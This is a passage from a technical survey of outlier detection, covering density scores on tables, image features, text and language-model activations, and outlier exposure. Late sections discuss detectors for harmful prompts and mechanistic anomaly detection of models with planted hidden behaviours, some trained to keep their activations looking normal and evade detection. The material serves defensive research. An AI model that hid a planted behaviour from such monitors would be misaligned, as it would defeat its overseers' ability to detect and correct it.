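| Local outlier factor | 0.8169 | 6.11 | 26% |
| Isolation forest | 0.8014 | 6.23 | 21% |

These averages somewhat overstate the performance of every method with settings to tune. Kim and colleagues ran each configuration ten times on all 47 datasets and kept the one with the highest average AUROC, which can't be computed without the test outliers. They chose from 27 configurations for the flow and five for local outlier factor, while two of the classical methods had no settings to tune.

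This doesn't seem to explain the flow's lead, because the flow is less sensitive to its settings than most competing neural methods. When the team chose the best settings separately for each dataset, the flow's average rose by only 0.012, while DRL's rose by 0.023 and another network's by 0.112. The flow still came first, but its lead over DRL shrank from about 0.02 to about 0.01.

More elaborate methods did not improve the average score. RealNVP, a more flexible flow, averaged 0.8480. The typicality test, which also flags inputs with unusually high likelihood, averaged 0.8184 with the same flow. On most of these tables, rows with very high likelihoods are apparently normal, and flagging them reduces accuracy.

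Real training data may also contain a few unnoticed outliers. To test the effect, the team mixed outliers into the training rows of three of the datasets. As the number of outliers rose from 1% to 5% of the number of normal rows, the AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.875 on one dataset, from 0.903 to 0.862 on another and from 0.920 to 0.901 on the third.

### When does a low score count as a failure?

An AUROC of 0.6 could mean that the likelihood is a bad score or that the outliers are hard to find by any method. To separate these cases, Kim and colleagues define a "counterintuitive" failure relative to other detectors. The flow fails in this sense on a dataset if

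(share of rivals with a higher AUROC than the flow) > β, and

(smallest margin by which any of those rivals beats it) > γ.

The definition is meant to cover cases like Glow's failure on house numbers, where its AUROC was 0.064 in one test while other detectors exceeded 0.9. None of the 47 tables met the definition at any of the tested settings, which used values of β from 8/13 to 12/13 and values of γ from 0.3 to 0.6.

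An AUROC below 0.5 may mean that a dataset is difficult for detectors in general, and the team concludes that this is true of the yeast dataset. The flow scored 0.4652 on it, so outliers tended to receive higher likelihoods than normal rows. Only seven of the 13 rivals did better, one of them by just 0.0002, and the best reached only 0.6315. Eight rivals also scored below 0.5.

The definition makes sense for choosing between a flow and another detector. It is less suited to testing whether likelihoods are inverted, because several detectors can be wrong for the same reason. If outliers lie in the middle of the normal data, like the jammed sensor's readings in an earlier section, most methods that look for unusual points will rank them as more normal than the normal data. Something like this may be happening on yeast, the only dataset where the typicality test clearly improved on the likelihood.

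The condition on the smallest margin is also lenient. If twelve rivals scored 0.95 and the flow scored 0.10, a thirteenth rival at 0.11 would be enough for the flow to pass. This leniency did not affect the result, because no rival beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any of the 47 tables. The simpler counts are more informative. The flow's AUROC was below 0.5 on one table and below 0.6 on five.

### Fewer columns and weaker correlations

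Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from images partly to dimension. Suppose normal rows have d independent columns, each following a standard Gaussian. Outliers average three standard deviations higher in one column, and their standard deviation is 10% smaller in every column. The average squared distance from the centre is then d for normal rows and 9 + 0.81d for outliers. With up to 47 columns, outliers have lower density on average, as a detector needs. From 48 columns on, their smaller spread outweighs the shift, and their average density is higher than that of normal rows.

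In general, for normal data from N(μ_P, σ_P² I) and outliers from N(μ_Q, σ_Q² I), the average log-likelihoods are inverted when

‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² < d (σ_P² − σ_Q²).

The paper extends this to other distributions with independent columns. If every column contributes to the inversion, the gap between the average log-likelihoods grows in proportion to d. The random variation typically grows only with √d, so the AUROC approaches zero.

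This describes how an inversion grows, but one can still occur in a small table, as it did with the jammed sensor's one-dimensional readings. The flow can also do well on a wide table, and it scored 0.875 on InternetAds, which has 1,555 columns, the most in ADBench.

To test the account on images, the team reduced CIFAR-100 photographs to roughly independent components and trained a RealNVP flow on them, with house numbers as outliers. The AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. When house numbers were the normal data, the same reduction lowered it from 0.993 to 0.862. Both results moved towards 0.5, which fits the account, but discarding components also removes information that any detector would need.

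The other part of the explanation is that the columns of a table are usually less correlated with one another than neighbouring pixels are. To measure this, the team divided each dataset's estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary, by its number of columns. The ratio was 0.004 for CIFAR-10 and between 0.39 and 0.81 for four of the tables.

The evidence that this ratio matters is thin. Of the 28 tables on which the flow ranked third or worse, 82% had a ratio below 0.5, but that figure is hard to interpret without the corresponding share for the other 19 tables. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets also differ in subject, type of anomaly and difficulty. They warn that their findings may not extend to genomic tables, which can have tens of thousands of strongly correlated columns.

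### Replacing pixels with features

A network trained on a large collection of images turns each picture into a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, its *features*. A detector can treat these lists as rows of a table and estimate their density. ADBench includes ten such datasets, made from images or texts, and Kim and colleagues trained flows on those too. On nine of the ten, the likelihood beat all six neural detectors they compared it with.

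The flow's AUROC varied widely between datasets. It was 0.9527 on features of CIFAR-10, 0.9100 on those of the industrial inspection set MVTec AD, 0.5842 on those of SVHN and 0.5013, no better than guessing, on film reviews from IMDb. These scores are not comparable with those from the earlier tests of photographs against house numbers, because for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, ADBench treats one class as normal and takes the outliers from the others. The SVHN task is therefore to tell one digit from the rest, and features that mainly describe objects in photographs are probably of little use for that.

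The team again attributes the lack of severe inversion to weaker correlation. The CIFAR-10 features have 512 dimensions and an estimated intrinsic dimension of 23, compared with 11 for the raw pixels. But the ratio of intrinsic to total dimensions is only about 0.045, much closer to the ratio for raw images than to those for the four tables. What the features describe probably matters more than how strongly they are correlated.

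### Mahalanobis distance as a Gaussian density

The best-known density score for features is much simpler than a flow. It requires a classifier and its labelled training images.

1. For every training image x, compute the features h(x), usually from the last layer before the classifier's output.
2. Average the features within each class c to get its centre, μ_c.
3. Subtract from each image's features the centre of its class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the remainders together.
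4. For a new image, compute its *Mahalanobis distance* to every centre, D_c(x) = (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).
5. Use the smallest of these distances as the score, and flag the image if it exceeds the threshold.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes distance relative to the usual spread in each direction. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 within each class. An image 3 units from the nearest centre along the first feature has a distance of 3²/2² = 2.25. An image 3 units away along the second has a distance of 3²/0.5² = 36, because normal images vary much less in that direction.

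To see why this is a density score, model each class as a Gaussian with centre μ_c and covariance Σ. The log-density of the features under class c is

log N(h(x); μ_c, Σ) = −½ D_c(x) − ½ log det(2πΣ).

The last term is the same for every class and every image, so the smallest distance corresponds to the highest class density. A full Gaussian mixture would add the densities of all the classes, but the nearest class usually dominates the sum.

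The method fits Gaussians to features that a network learned for another purpose. *Hierarchical Visual Categories Modeling* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the network to produce features that suit the density model. It learns the features together with a mixture of Gaussians for each class, and scores new images by weighted sums of Mahalanobis distances.

### Features that overlap and features that distract

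Training a network to sort images into classes does not require it to learn features that distinguish those classes from anything else. Li and colleagues trained a network that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

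To measure how much of a detector's error comes from such overlap, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The outliers came from ImageNet-OOD (photographs of other classes), Textures and iNaturalist. For each network and outlier set, they trained a classifier on the features of both normal images and outliers, then tested it on held-out images. They treated its AUROC as an upper limit for any score based on the same features, because real detectors don't have access to those outliers. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder outliers from normal images.

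Their classifier is linear, so the limit is only approximate. A curved boundary, like those of the Mahalanobis distance, could in principle do better. The idea is still sound, because if two images have identical features, no score computed from those features can distinguish them.

The Mahalanobis distance usually fell short of this limit because it also counts features that are irrelevant to the outliers. Suppose outliers are shifted by three standard deviations in one direction and are otherwise like the normal data. The distance has an AUROC of 0.97 when computed from that direction alone. This drops to about 0.76 with 31 irrelevant directions added and about 0.56 with 767 added, because their random variation obscures the shift.

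To estimate how much this harms detection in real networks, Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in normal images and outliers combined, and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, it closed nearly all of the gap to the linear classifier.

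Which directions are relevant depends on the outliers. Choosing the best 32 directions for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. Discarding the distracting features therefore requires knowing which outliers to expect, so it can't be done for outliers in general.

A partial remedy subtracts a second distance, measured from the centre of all normal features with a single covariance matrix that ignores the classes. This *relative Mahalanobis distance* is a likelihood ratio like those in the previous section, with one broad Gaussian as the background model. Directions in which the two models match cancel out. But both models are fitted to normal data, which doesn't show which features matter for a particular outlier. On the vision transformers, Li and colleagues found that the relative distance gave little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD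 and sometimes made detection worse.

### A worse Gaussian model that detects better

The same team also tested whether a better density model of the features detects outliers better. They fitted one Gaussian per class to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, with the shared covariance matrix Σ that the Mahalanobis distance uses. Then they gradually replaced Σ with the identity matrix, which treats every feature as independent and equally variable. The likelihood of normal test images fell, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step.

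A possible reason is that Σ⁻¹ gives the most weight to directions in which normal features vary least. A small deviation in such a direction may be only noise, but it can dominate the distance. Replacing Σ⁻¹ with the identity matrix removes this extra weight, so the score becomes the ordinary squared distance to the nearest centre. The identity matrix describes the normal data poorly, but it may better match how these outliers differ from normal data.

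This resembles the earlier example in which a misplaced Gaussian detected outliers from N(2, 1) better than the correct one did. These results do not show that fitting badly is a good strategy, because other outliers might differ in the low-variance directions, and then the covariance matrix would help.

### What normalising the features recovers

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) investigated why the Mahalanobis distance works well with some networks and badly with others that classify equally well. They tested it on NINCO, a set of outlier images checked to contain no ImageNet classes, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images. With a SwinV2 network that classified 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, the method accepted 58.2% of the outliers. With an older vision transformer that classified 84.5% correctly, it accepted 31.3%.

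The difference came largely from the length of the feature vector, √(h₁² + h₂² + …). If the features of a class were Gaussian, their lengths would all be close to √(tr Σ + ‖μ_c‖²), for the same reason that samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie in a thin shell. In the SwinV2 network, the lengths varied much more, both within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors received small distances whether or not they were outliers, so the detector accepted many outliers with short vectors.

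Plain images were among the worst cases. An all-black or single-coloured picture tends to produce weak activity in the network and therefore short features.

The remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length, h(x)/‖h(x)‖, before computing the centres, covariance matrix and distances. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that the resulting score has no settings to tune, so it doesn't require outliers for tuning.

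On NINCO, normalisation reduced the share of outliers accepted with SwinV2 from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 networks and five outlier sets, the average share fell from 42.5% to 34.9% for the ordinary distance and from 41.8% to 38.9% for the relative distance. The classifier's own confidence averaged 52.7%. Normalisation improved the ordinary distance in 41 of the 44 networks. In two of the three exceptions, the lengths already roughly matched the predictions of a Gaussian model.

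Müller and Hein show that normalised features fit the Gaussian model better, whereas replacing the covariance matrix improved detection despite worsening the fit. Normalisation removes the features' length, which interfered with detection in most of these networks. Replacing the covariance matrix keeps all the features but changes their weights. Both may help by reducing the influence of something irrelevant. This can improve or worsen the fit to normal data, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

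### What pretraining and scale add

In the same tests, the results depend heavily on the network's earlier training. The table gives the average share of outliers accepted across the five sets, so lower is better. ImageNet-21k is a larger labelled collection with about 21,000 classes. CLIP and SigLIP are vision-language models, which learn to match images with their captions. The versions here had further training to classify ImageNet photographs.

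| Network | Earlier training | Mahalanobis distance | With normalised features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2, base | None beyond ImageNet-1k | 46.3% | 37.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2, base | ImageNet-21k | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| SwinV2, base | None beyond ImageNet-1k | 47.9% | 40.1% |
| SwinV2, base | ImageNet-21k | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| Vision transformer, base | CLIP | 43.2% | 28.1% |
| Vision transformer, large | CLIP | 28.2% | 22.4% |
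| Vision transformer, huge | CLIP | 27.1% | 22.0% |
| Vision transformer | SigLIP | 28.8% | 24.5% |

For ConvNeXtV2, broader pretraining helped much more than normalisation. Normalisation recovered 15 percentage points for the smallest CLIP model. Müller and Hein also report that a CLIP-based network failed 14 of 17 tests on simple synthetic images, such as noise, by accepting more than 10% of the images. After normalisation it passed all 17. Larger models did better up to a point, but with normalised features, moving from the large CLIP model to the huge one gained less than half a percentage point.

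*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that scale also makes the choice of score less important. When the features capture the relevant differences only weakly, the best score can depend on the dataset. In larger pretrained networks, the same differences can be detected both by distances from the normal data as a whole and by scores based on local properties such as gradients and curvature.

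That would reduce the problem of irrelevant features, but other results suggest the problem remains substantial. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) found that no detector performed consistently across models. The relative Mahalanobis distance, for instance, did best where the features of each class formed compact clusters.

Li and colleagues tested 12 networks of increasing size, up to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large model trained on internet images without labels. Even with that model's features, a classifier trained on both normal images and ImageNet-OOD fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC. The best of six ordinary detectors did worse, and choosing the features with knowledge of the outliers made up much of the difference. Features that distinguish these outliers emerge very slowly as networks grow.

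Some of the benefit of pretraining may also come from networks having already seen the outliers. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21k. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks, using the classifier's confidence as the score, and found that those pretrained on ImageNet-21k had a much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD than others of similar accuracy. These networks had already learned from labelled examples of the outlier classes, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would handle a class that was missing from the pretraining data too.

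## Density scores for text and language models

A language model gives every text a probability, so it is a density model for data made of discrete symbols instead of measurements. Its likelihoods can be as badly inverted as those of image models, and the reason is easier to see in text.

### Length and repetition

Language models work with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Most are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it, so the surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. A token's surprisal is never negative, so adding a token can't lower the total. Suppose a model fine-tuned on news reports scores the three texts below. The probabilities are made up, and each word counts as one token.

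| Text | Token probabilities | Total surprisal | Per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved the new budget | 1/8, 1/64, 1/16, 1/4, 1/16, 1/32 | 24 bits | 4 bits | 16 |
| no no no no no no | 1/1024, 1/16, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 18 bits | 3 bits | 8 |
| Buy now | 1/512, 1/32 | 14 bits | 7 bits | 128 |

The news sentence has the highest total surprisal of the three. Dividing each total by the number of tokens gives an average that corrects the ranking of the short advertisement. With surprisal measured in bits, *perplexity* is 2 raised to the power of this average. A perplexity of 16 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 16 equally likely tokens.

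A detector that flags high perplexity would still accept the repetitive text before the news sentence. Once the pattern is clear, each further "no" adds only one bit, so a hundred of them would average about 1.1 bits each.

Text length can have an extreme effect on likelihood scores. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used posts from online discussion groups as normal data and single sentences from film reviews as outliers. The likelihood from Llama-7B, an open language model, had an AUROC of 0.008 because the posts were much longer than the sentences, and nearly every post received a lower likelihood than nearly every sentence. With full-length film reviews as the outliers, the AUROC was 0.755.

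### Recoding and random typing

Le Lan and Dinh's objection that density depends on the coordinates does not apply to text. Text is discrete, so each text has a probability that does not change when it is stored in another character encoding. The choice of units matters only when the log-probability is divided by length, as in perplexity. If two models assign the same probability to any given text but split words into different tokens, their perplexities could rank texts differently.

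Scoring text by its probability still involves a choice of outlier distribution, because by the likelihood-ratio argument a threshold on probability is best when outliers are uniformly distributed. Zhang and colleagues compare uniformly distributed text to the output of a monkey at a typewriter. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ sequences of ten tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish, but most texts a detector has to catch are ordinary language on a different topic.

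### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Zhang and colleagues therefore use a general language model to represent the outliers. Many organisations already have a *base model*, trained on a wide range of text, and a copy fine-tuned on their own material. A text's score is its log-probability under the base model minus its log-probability under the fine-tuned copy, as in Schirrmeister and colleagues' image detector.

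In the example, suppose the base model encodes the news sentence in 33 bits, the repetition in 17 and the advertisement in 12 (also made-up figures). Fine-tuning lowered the count for the news sentence by 9 bits but raised it by 1 for the repetition and by 2 for the advertisement. The scores are therefore −9, 1 and 2, and both outliers score higher than the normal text. Length and repetition affect both models alike, so their effects largely cancel.

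The table gives AUROCs for Llama-7B. No detector in it trained on outliers.

| Normal data | Outliers | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion-group posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Discussion-group posts | Full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests an assistant supports (CLINC150) | Requests it does not support | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary email (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
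| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The ratio assumes that outliers resemble the natural language the base model represents, and the last row shows a case where they don't. Spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so the monkey at the typewriter is a better stand-in for their messages. The ratio did even worse with the larger Llama-13B, at 0.810. Fine-tuning the base model on spam as well, then comparing the two fine-tuned models, raised the AUROC for text messages to 1.000 with Llama-7B, but this requires examples of the outliers.

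Short questions are a harder case. The team tried to detect when chatbots specialised in mathematics, law or medicine were given questions from other subjects. For one mathematical model, the ratio computed on the question alone scored 0.214 against general reading-comprehension questions. The team then let the model answer and included the answer in the score. The ratio for the answer given the question reached 0.739 on the same test. For a legal model tested on questions about everyday physical tasks, however, that ratio scored 0.0045, while the ratio for the answer alone scored 0.992. Only the ratio for the answer alone stayed above 0.5 in every test. Zhang and colleagues say it is hard to tell in advance which version will work best, so choosing one requires some outliers to test it on.

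### Averages that hide unusual tokens

Detectors can also use the features that a language model computes for each token. The usual method averages these features over the text and measures the Mahalanobis distance from this average to the averages of normal texts. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows how averaging can fail. Suppose every normal text has two tokens, one with features near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1), while every outlier has tokens near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). All the averages lie close to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the two groups, even though their tokens have different features.

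AP-OOD replaces the plain average with *attention pooling*, a weighted average in which a token with features z gets a weight proportional to exp(β z·w). The vector w is a learned query, and β controls how selective the weighting is. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1 in the example, the tokens of a normal text have products z·w of 2 and −2 and weights of 0.982 and 0.018, so the weighted average of the products is about 1.93. Both tokens of an outlier have a product of 0, so their average is 0.

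The full detector uses many queries. For each query, it computes this weighted average once over the new text and once over all the training tokens together, then adds up the squared differences between the two averages. Training on normal texts makes this sum small, and a penalty stops the queries from shrinking to zero. If β = 0, all weights are equal, and if there are also as many queries as features, the score becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

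Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model that summarizes BBC news articles, with outliers from other news publishers, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. They also tested it on an English-to-French translation model, with outliers that included legal, medical and religious texts, film subtitles and other news. The table gives AUROCs. Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal data close to a single point.

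| Score | Summaries, CNN and Daily Mail articles | Summaries, mean of four sets | Translation, mean of eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the model's output | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Mahalanobis distance, input features | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Deep SVDD, input features | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| AP-OOD, input features | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| AP-OOD, output features | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

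At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs, AP-OOD accepted an average of 4.7% of outliers on summarization, compared with 27.8% for Deep SVDD. On translation, it accepted 70.4%, compared with 77.1% for perplexity, the best previous method. The translation averages include news articles that may differ little from the training text, so some errors may be unavoidable.

Perplexity here is computed from the probability the model assigns to its own summary or translation, not to the input. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that it works better for translation because a source sentence has few acceptable translations, so high perplexity points to an unfamiliar input. An article has many good summaries, so perplexity can be high even when the article is normal.

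AP-OOD also worked on sound. With recordings of seven types of machine as normal data and eight other types as outliers, it accepted 22.4% of outliers, while a score based on a classifier's confidence accepted 36.4%. Hofmann's team warn that results on particular datasets may be weak evidence of performance on the many plausible outliers that nobody has tested.

### Harmful prompts as outliers

Companies that run language models want to catch harmful requests, but people keep finding new ways to phrase them. One approach is to model ordinary prompts and flag anything that doesn't fit. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected about 40,000 harmless prompts and used three pretrained text models to turn each into features. Their detector measures where a new prompt lies relative to its nearest neighbours, then scores these measurements with a Gaussian mixture or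 a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data. Some of the neighbours are other prompts in the test batch, so a prompt's score depends partly on the rest of the batch.

The support vector version had an AUROC of 0.994 on OffensEval, a set of offensive social-media posts. At the threshold that caught 95% of these posts, it flagged 2% of harmless prompts, while DuoGuard, a classifier trained on known harmful text, flagged 75%. But on BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions, the better of the two versions scored 0.728 and DuoGuard scored 0.853. On XSTest, whose prompts are close to the line between harmful and harmless, the scores were 0.679 and 0.842.

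The difference probably has to do with style. The harmless prompts in these tests were instructions to an assistant, and social-media posts look unlike instructions whether or not they are offensive. The prompts in BeaverTails and XSTest are written much more like the normal data, so a detector has to respond to what the prompts request. In a separate test on harmless prompts that sound alarming, the Gaussian mixture had a false alarm rate of 22%, compared with 44% for DuoGuard and 15% for Llama Guard, another trained classifier.

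Other detectors use a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) finds the main direction of variation among the activations of 200 harmless prompts and fits a Gaussian to the angles between those activations and that direction. This method detected harmful prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.937 in all six model variants. The harmful prompts formed something like a class, since their angles varied only about a ninth as much as those of harmless prompts. But their angles were larger than those of harmless prompts in one model family and smaller in another, so the detector has to flag deviations in both directions.

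In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) also calibrated their detector on 200 clean examples. It measures how much the activations change from each layer to the next and flags unusual patterns of change. It flagged 27% of plainly worded harmful requests in Llama-3-8B and 92% in Qwen2.5-14B. A request can be harmful without causing unusual activity in a given model, and how often this happens cannot be estimated from the clean examples.

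### Classifiers tested on unfamiliar sources

Classifiers trained on known harmful prompts look almost perfect when the test prompts come from the same collections as the training prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, using 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. The AUROC was 0.996 when every collection was represented in training, but fell to 0.912 when the classifiers were tested on collections left out of training one at a time. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

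Many of the collections are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a classifier can label their prompts just by recognising the source. Fomin found that a classifier could identify the source collection 96.6% of the time. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples or removing the directions that identify the source, did not solve the problem.

Classifiers generalise worse when their training set is narrower. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections, but detected only 0% to 30.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, a harmful collection absent from training. Using larger language models did not reliably improve the results.

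To find out what the classifiers had learned, the team rewrote harmful requests so that they kept their grammar but asked for something innocent, such as how to bake bread. The classifiers still labelled most of them harmful, with accuracies between 8% and 37%. Where the team then rephrased the innocent requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the phrasing had affected the labels more than the subject had.

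These accuracies depend on a fixed threshold, whereas Fomin's AUROCs depend only on how the scores are ranked. A shift that moves all the scores in one direction can greatly reduce accuracy and leave the ranking fairly good, so the two sets of results are easier to reconcile than they look. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), which classifies prompts by how their activations develop from layer to layer, reports a smaller loss of 4 to 8 points in F1, a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms. Leaving out a collection does not always leave out a type of prompt, since two collections may contain the same type. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) proposes holding out each type in turn.

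Detectors fitted to ordinary prompts avoid learning the quirks of particular harmful collections, but they can still learn those of the harmless collections they are fitted to. Ganguly and colleagues fitted their detector without any harmful prompts, so every harmful collection was new to it, yet its AUROC still ranged from under 0.7 to over 0.99. The trained classifiers did better on harmful requests in ordinary phrasing.

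### Unusual behaviour inside a model

A model can give a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* is meant to flag such cases by comparing the model's internal processing with its processing on trusted examples. Researchers usually test it on models in which they have planted an unusual behaviour.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another. They fitted detectors to easy questions with names from the first group, then tested them on hard questions with new names from both groups. Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B.

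Results varied widely between the tasks behind these averages. On arithmetic, the best detectors were nearly perfect for both models. On Llama's five other tasks, the average over detectors was between 0.415 and 0.529. Llama had not properly learned the faulty behaviour on three of those five, so there was little to detect. On the other two, which asked about city populations and sentiment, Llama had learned the behaviour, but most detectors still missed it. An earlier version of the test with only two names was easier on nearly every task, which suggests that the detectors were partly responding to the names.

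The density of a normalizing flow did poorly, averaging 0.581, while the Mahalanobis distance computed on the same flow's output reached 0.737. This is weak evidence against density scores, because the team trained the flow on the base model's activations and fitted only the Mahalanobis distance to the trusted examples, which defined what counted as normal.

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that methods that trace which parts of a network affect its answer did not consistently beat methods that use only activations. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the results on Llama discouraging and finds that detection depended on the distance between the average activations for the two groups of names. A score based on distance from normal activations can't detect a behaviour that barely changes them.

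Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations because an adversary can train a model to keep them looking normal. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how its loss changes on a new input and on trusted examples. If the input uses the same mechanism as the trusted examples, the losses should rise and fall together, so a low correlation is suspicious. The method's AUROC was at least 0.98 on several types of planted behaviour in language models, including models trained to hide it.

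*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) also reports reliable detection. The method trains a public model to imitate a suspect model's activations on harmless text, then flags prompts on which the two still differ, because the copy could not have learned the hidden behaviour from that text.

All these methods need trusted examples without the behaviour. Min and colleagues tested their detector on 56 combinations of model, task and planted behaviour. In two of them, the fine-tuned model also misbehaved on clean inputs, and the detector missed about 77% of the cases it should have flagged. The team left both combinations out of its main averages. Including the one for Llama-3 raises that model's average miss rate from 4.2% to 9.4%.

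## Training a detector on example outliers

Nearly all the detectors described so far learn from normal data and rely on an assumption about outliers. The alternative is to collect some outliers and train on them. The usual objection is that outliers vary so much that a new kind may not resemble any of the examples. In tests on photographs, training on outliers has worked much better than one would expect from this objection, but in other tests it has made detectors worse.

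### A class for everything else

The most direct method is to give a classifier one more class. A network that recognises ten kinds of object gets an eleventh output, "none of these", and trains on other pictures with that label. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) name three problems with this method.

Training a detector on example outliers requires defining the outlier class, which could include every possible grid of pixels or only natural photographs. A finite set of examples then has to capture the diversity of that class. The model also has to become much more complex to represent this diversity, which Shafaei and colleagues consider the most prohibitive problem. They think the method may work on low-dimensional inputs but expect it to get worse as the dimension grows. In their tests, an ordinary classifier trained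 on one set of outliers did not generalize well to others.

Defining an outlier class means choosing a distribution of outliers. An ideal classifier's probability for "none of these" rises with the ratio of an input's likelihood under the training outliers to its likelihood under the normal data. This ratio is the best score for detecting outliers from the same source, but it can be almost completely wrong for outliers from other sources, as in the earlier Gaussian example.

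### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, keep the original classes and train the classifier to be unsure about outliers. The loss is

average of −log f_y(x) over normal inputs + λ · average of H(x′) over example outliers,

where H(x′) = −(1/K) Σ log f_c(x′).

Here f_c(x) is the probability the classifier gives to class c, y is the correct class and K is the number of classes. The first term is the usual classification loss. The second term is lowest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the classes. With ten classes, H is 2.30 if each gets a probability of 0.1, and 4.15 if one gets 0.91 and the others get 0.01 each. The detector then flags inputs whose highest class probability is low.

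For small images, the team took example outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web picture collection mentioned earlier, after removing any pictures that also appear in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. For larger photographs, they used an ImageNet collection with about 22,000 classes, leaving out the standard 1,000 classes, and for text they used Wikipedia. They used separate validation outliers to choose λ, setting it to 0.5 for images and 1 for text. They then tested on outlier sets not used in training or tuning, such as noise, textures and scenes. The table gives average AUROCs.

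| Normal data | Classifier's confidence | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of object) | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| Film reviews | 0.616 | 0.893 |

Training on example outliers cut false alarms on CIFAR-10 from 34.9% of normal images to 9.5%, at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers. It also helped with some outliers that looked nothing like the examples. A house-number classifier trained with photographs as outliers became better at detecting icons, including emojis. At the threshold that catches 95% of the icons, its false alarms fell from 11.4% to 0.3%.

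These results are good evidence that training on outliers can transfer to new datasets, but weaker evidence that it can transfer to new kinds of outlier. A huge sample of web pictures probably includes many textures, rooms and landscapes similar to those in the test sets, even after duplicates are removed.

Outlier exposure also works with density models. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss for each pair of a normal image and an outlier:

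max{0, d + surprisal(normal image) − surprisal(outlier)},

where d is the number of pixels. The loss disappears once the outlier's surprisal is higher by at least one unit per pixel. The AUROC rose from 0.158 to 0.758 on house numbers and from 0.524 to 0.685 on CIFAR-100. This corrects the inverted ranking, but the detector is still not very useful on house numbers. Catching 95% of them meant flagging 87% of normal photographs.

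Variety in the examples mattered more than their number. Reducing the web pictures to 50,000 made almost no difference. When the team trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with classes from CIFAR-100 as outliers, detection improved markedly as the number of outlier classes rose from 10 to 30, but barely improved beyond that. Using the ten CIFAR-10 classes as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly helped.

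### Outliers made to order

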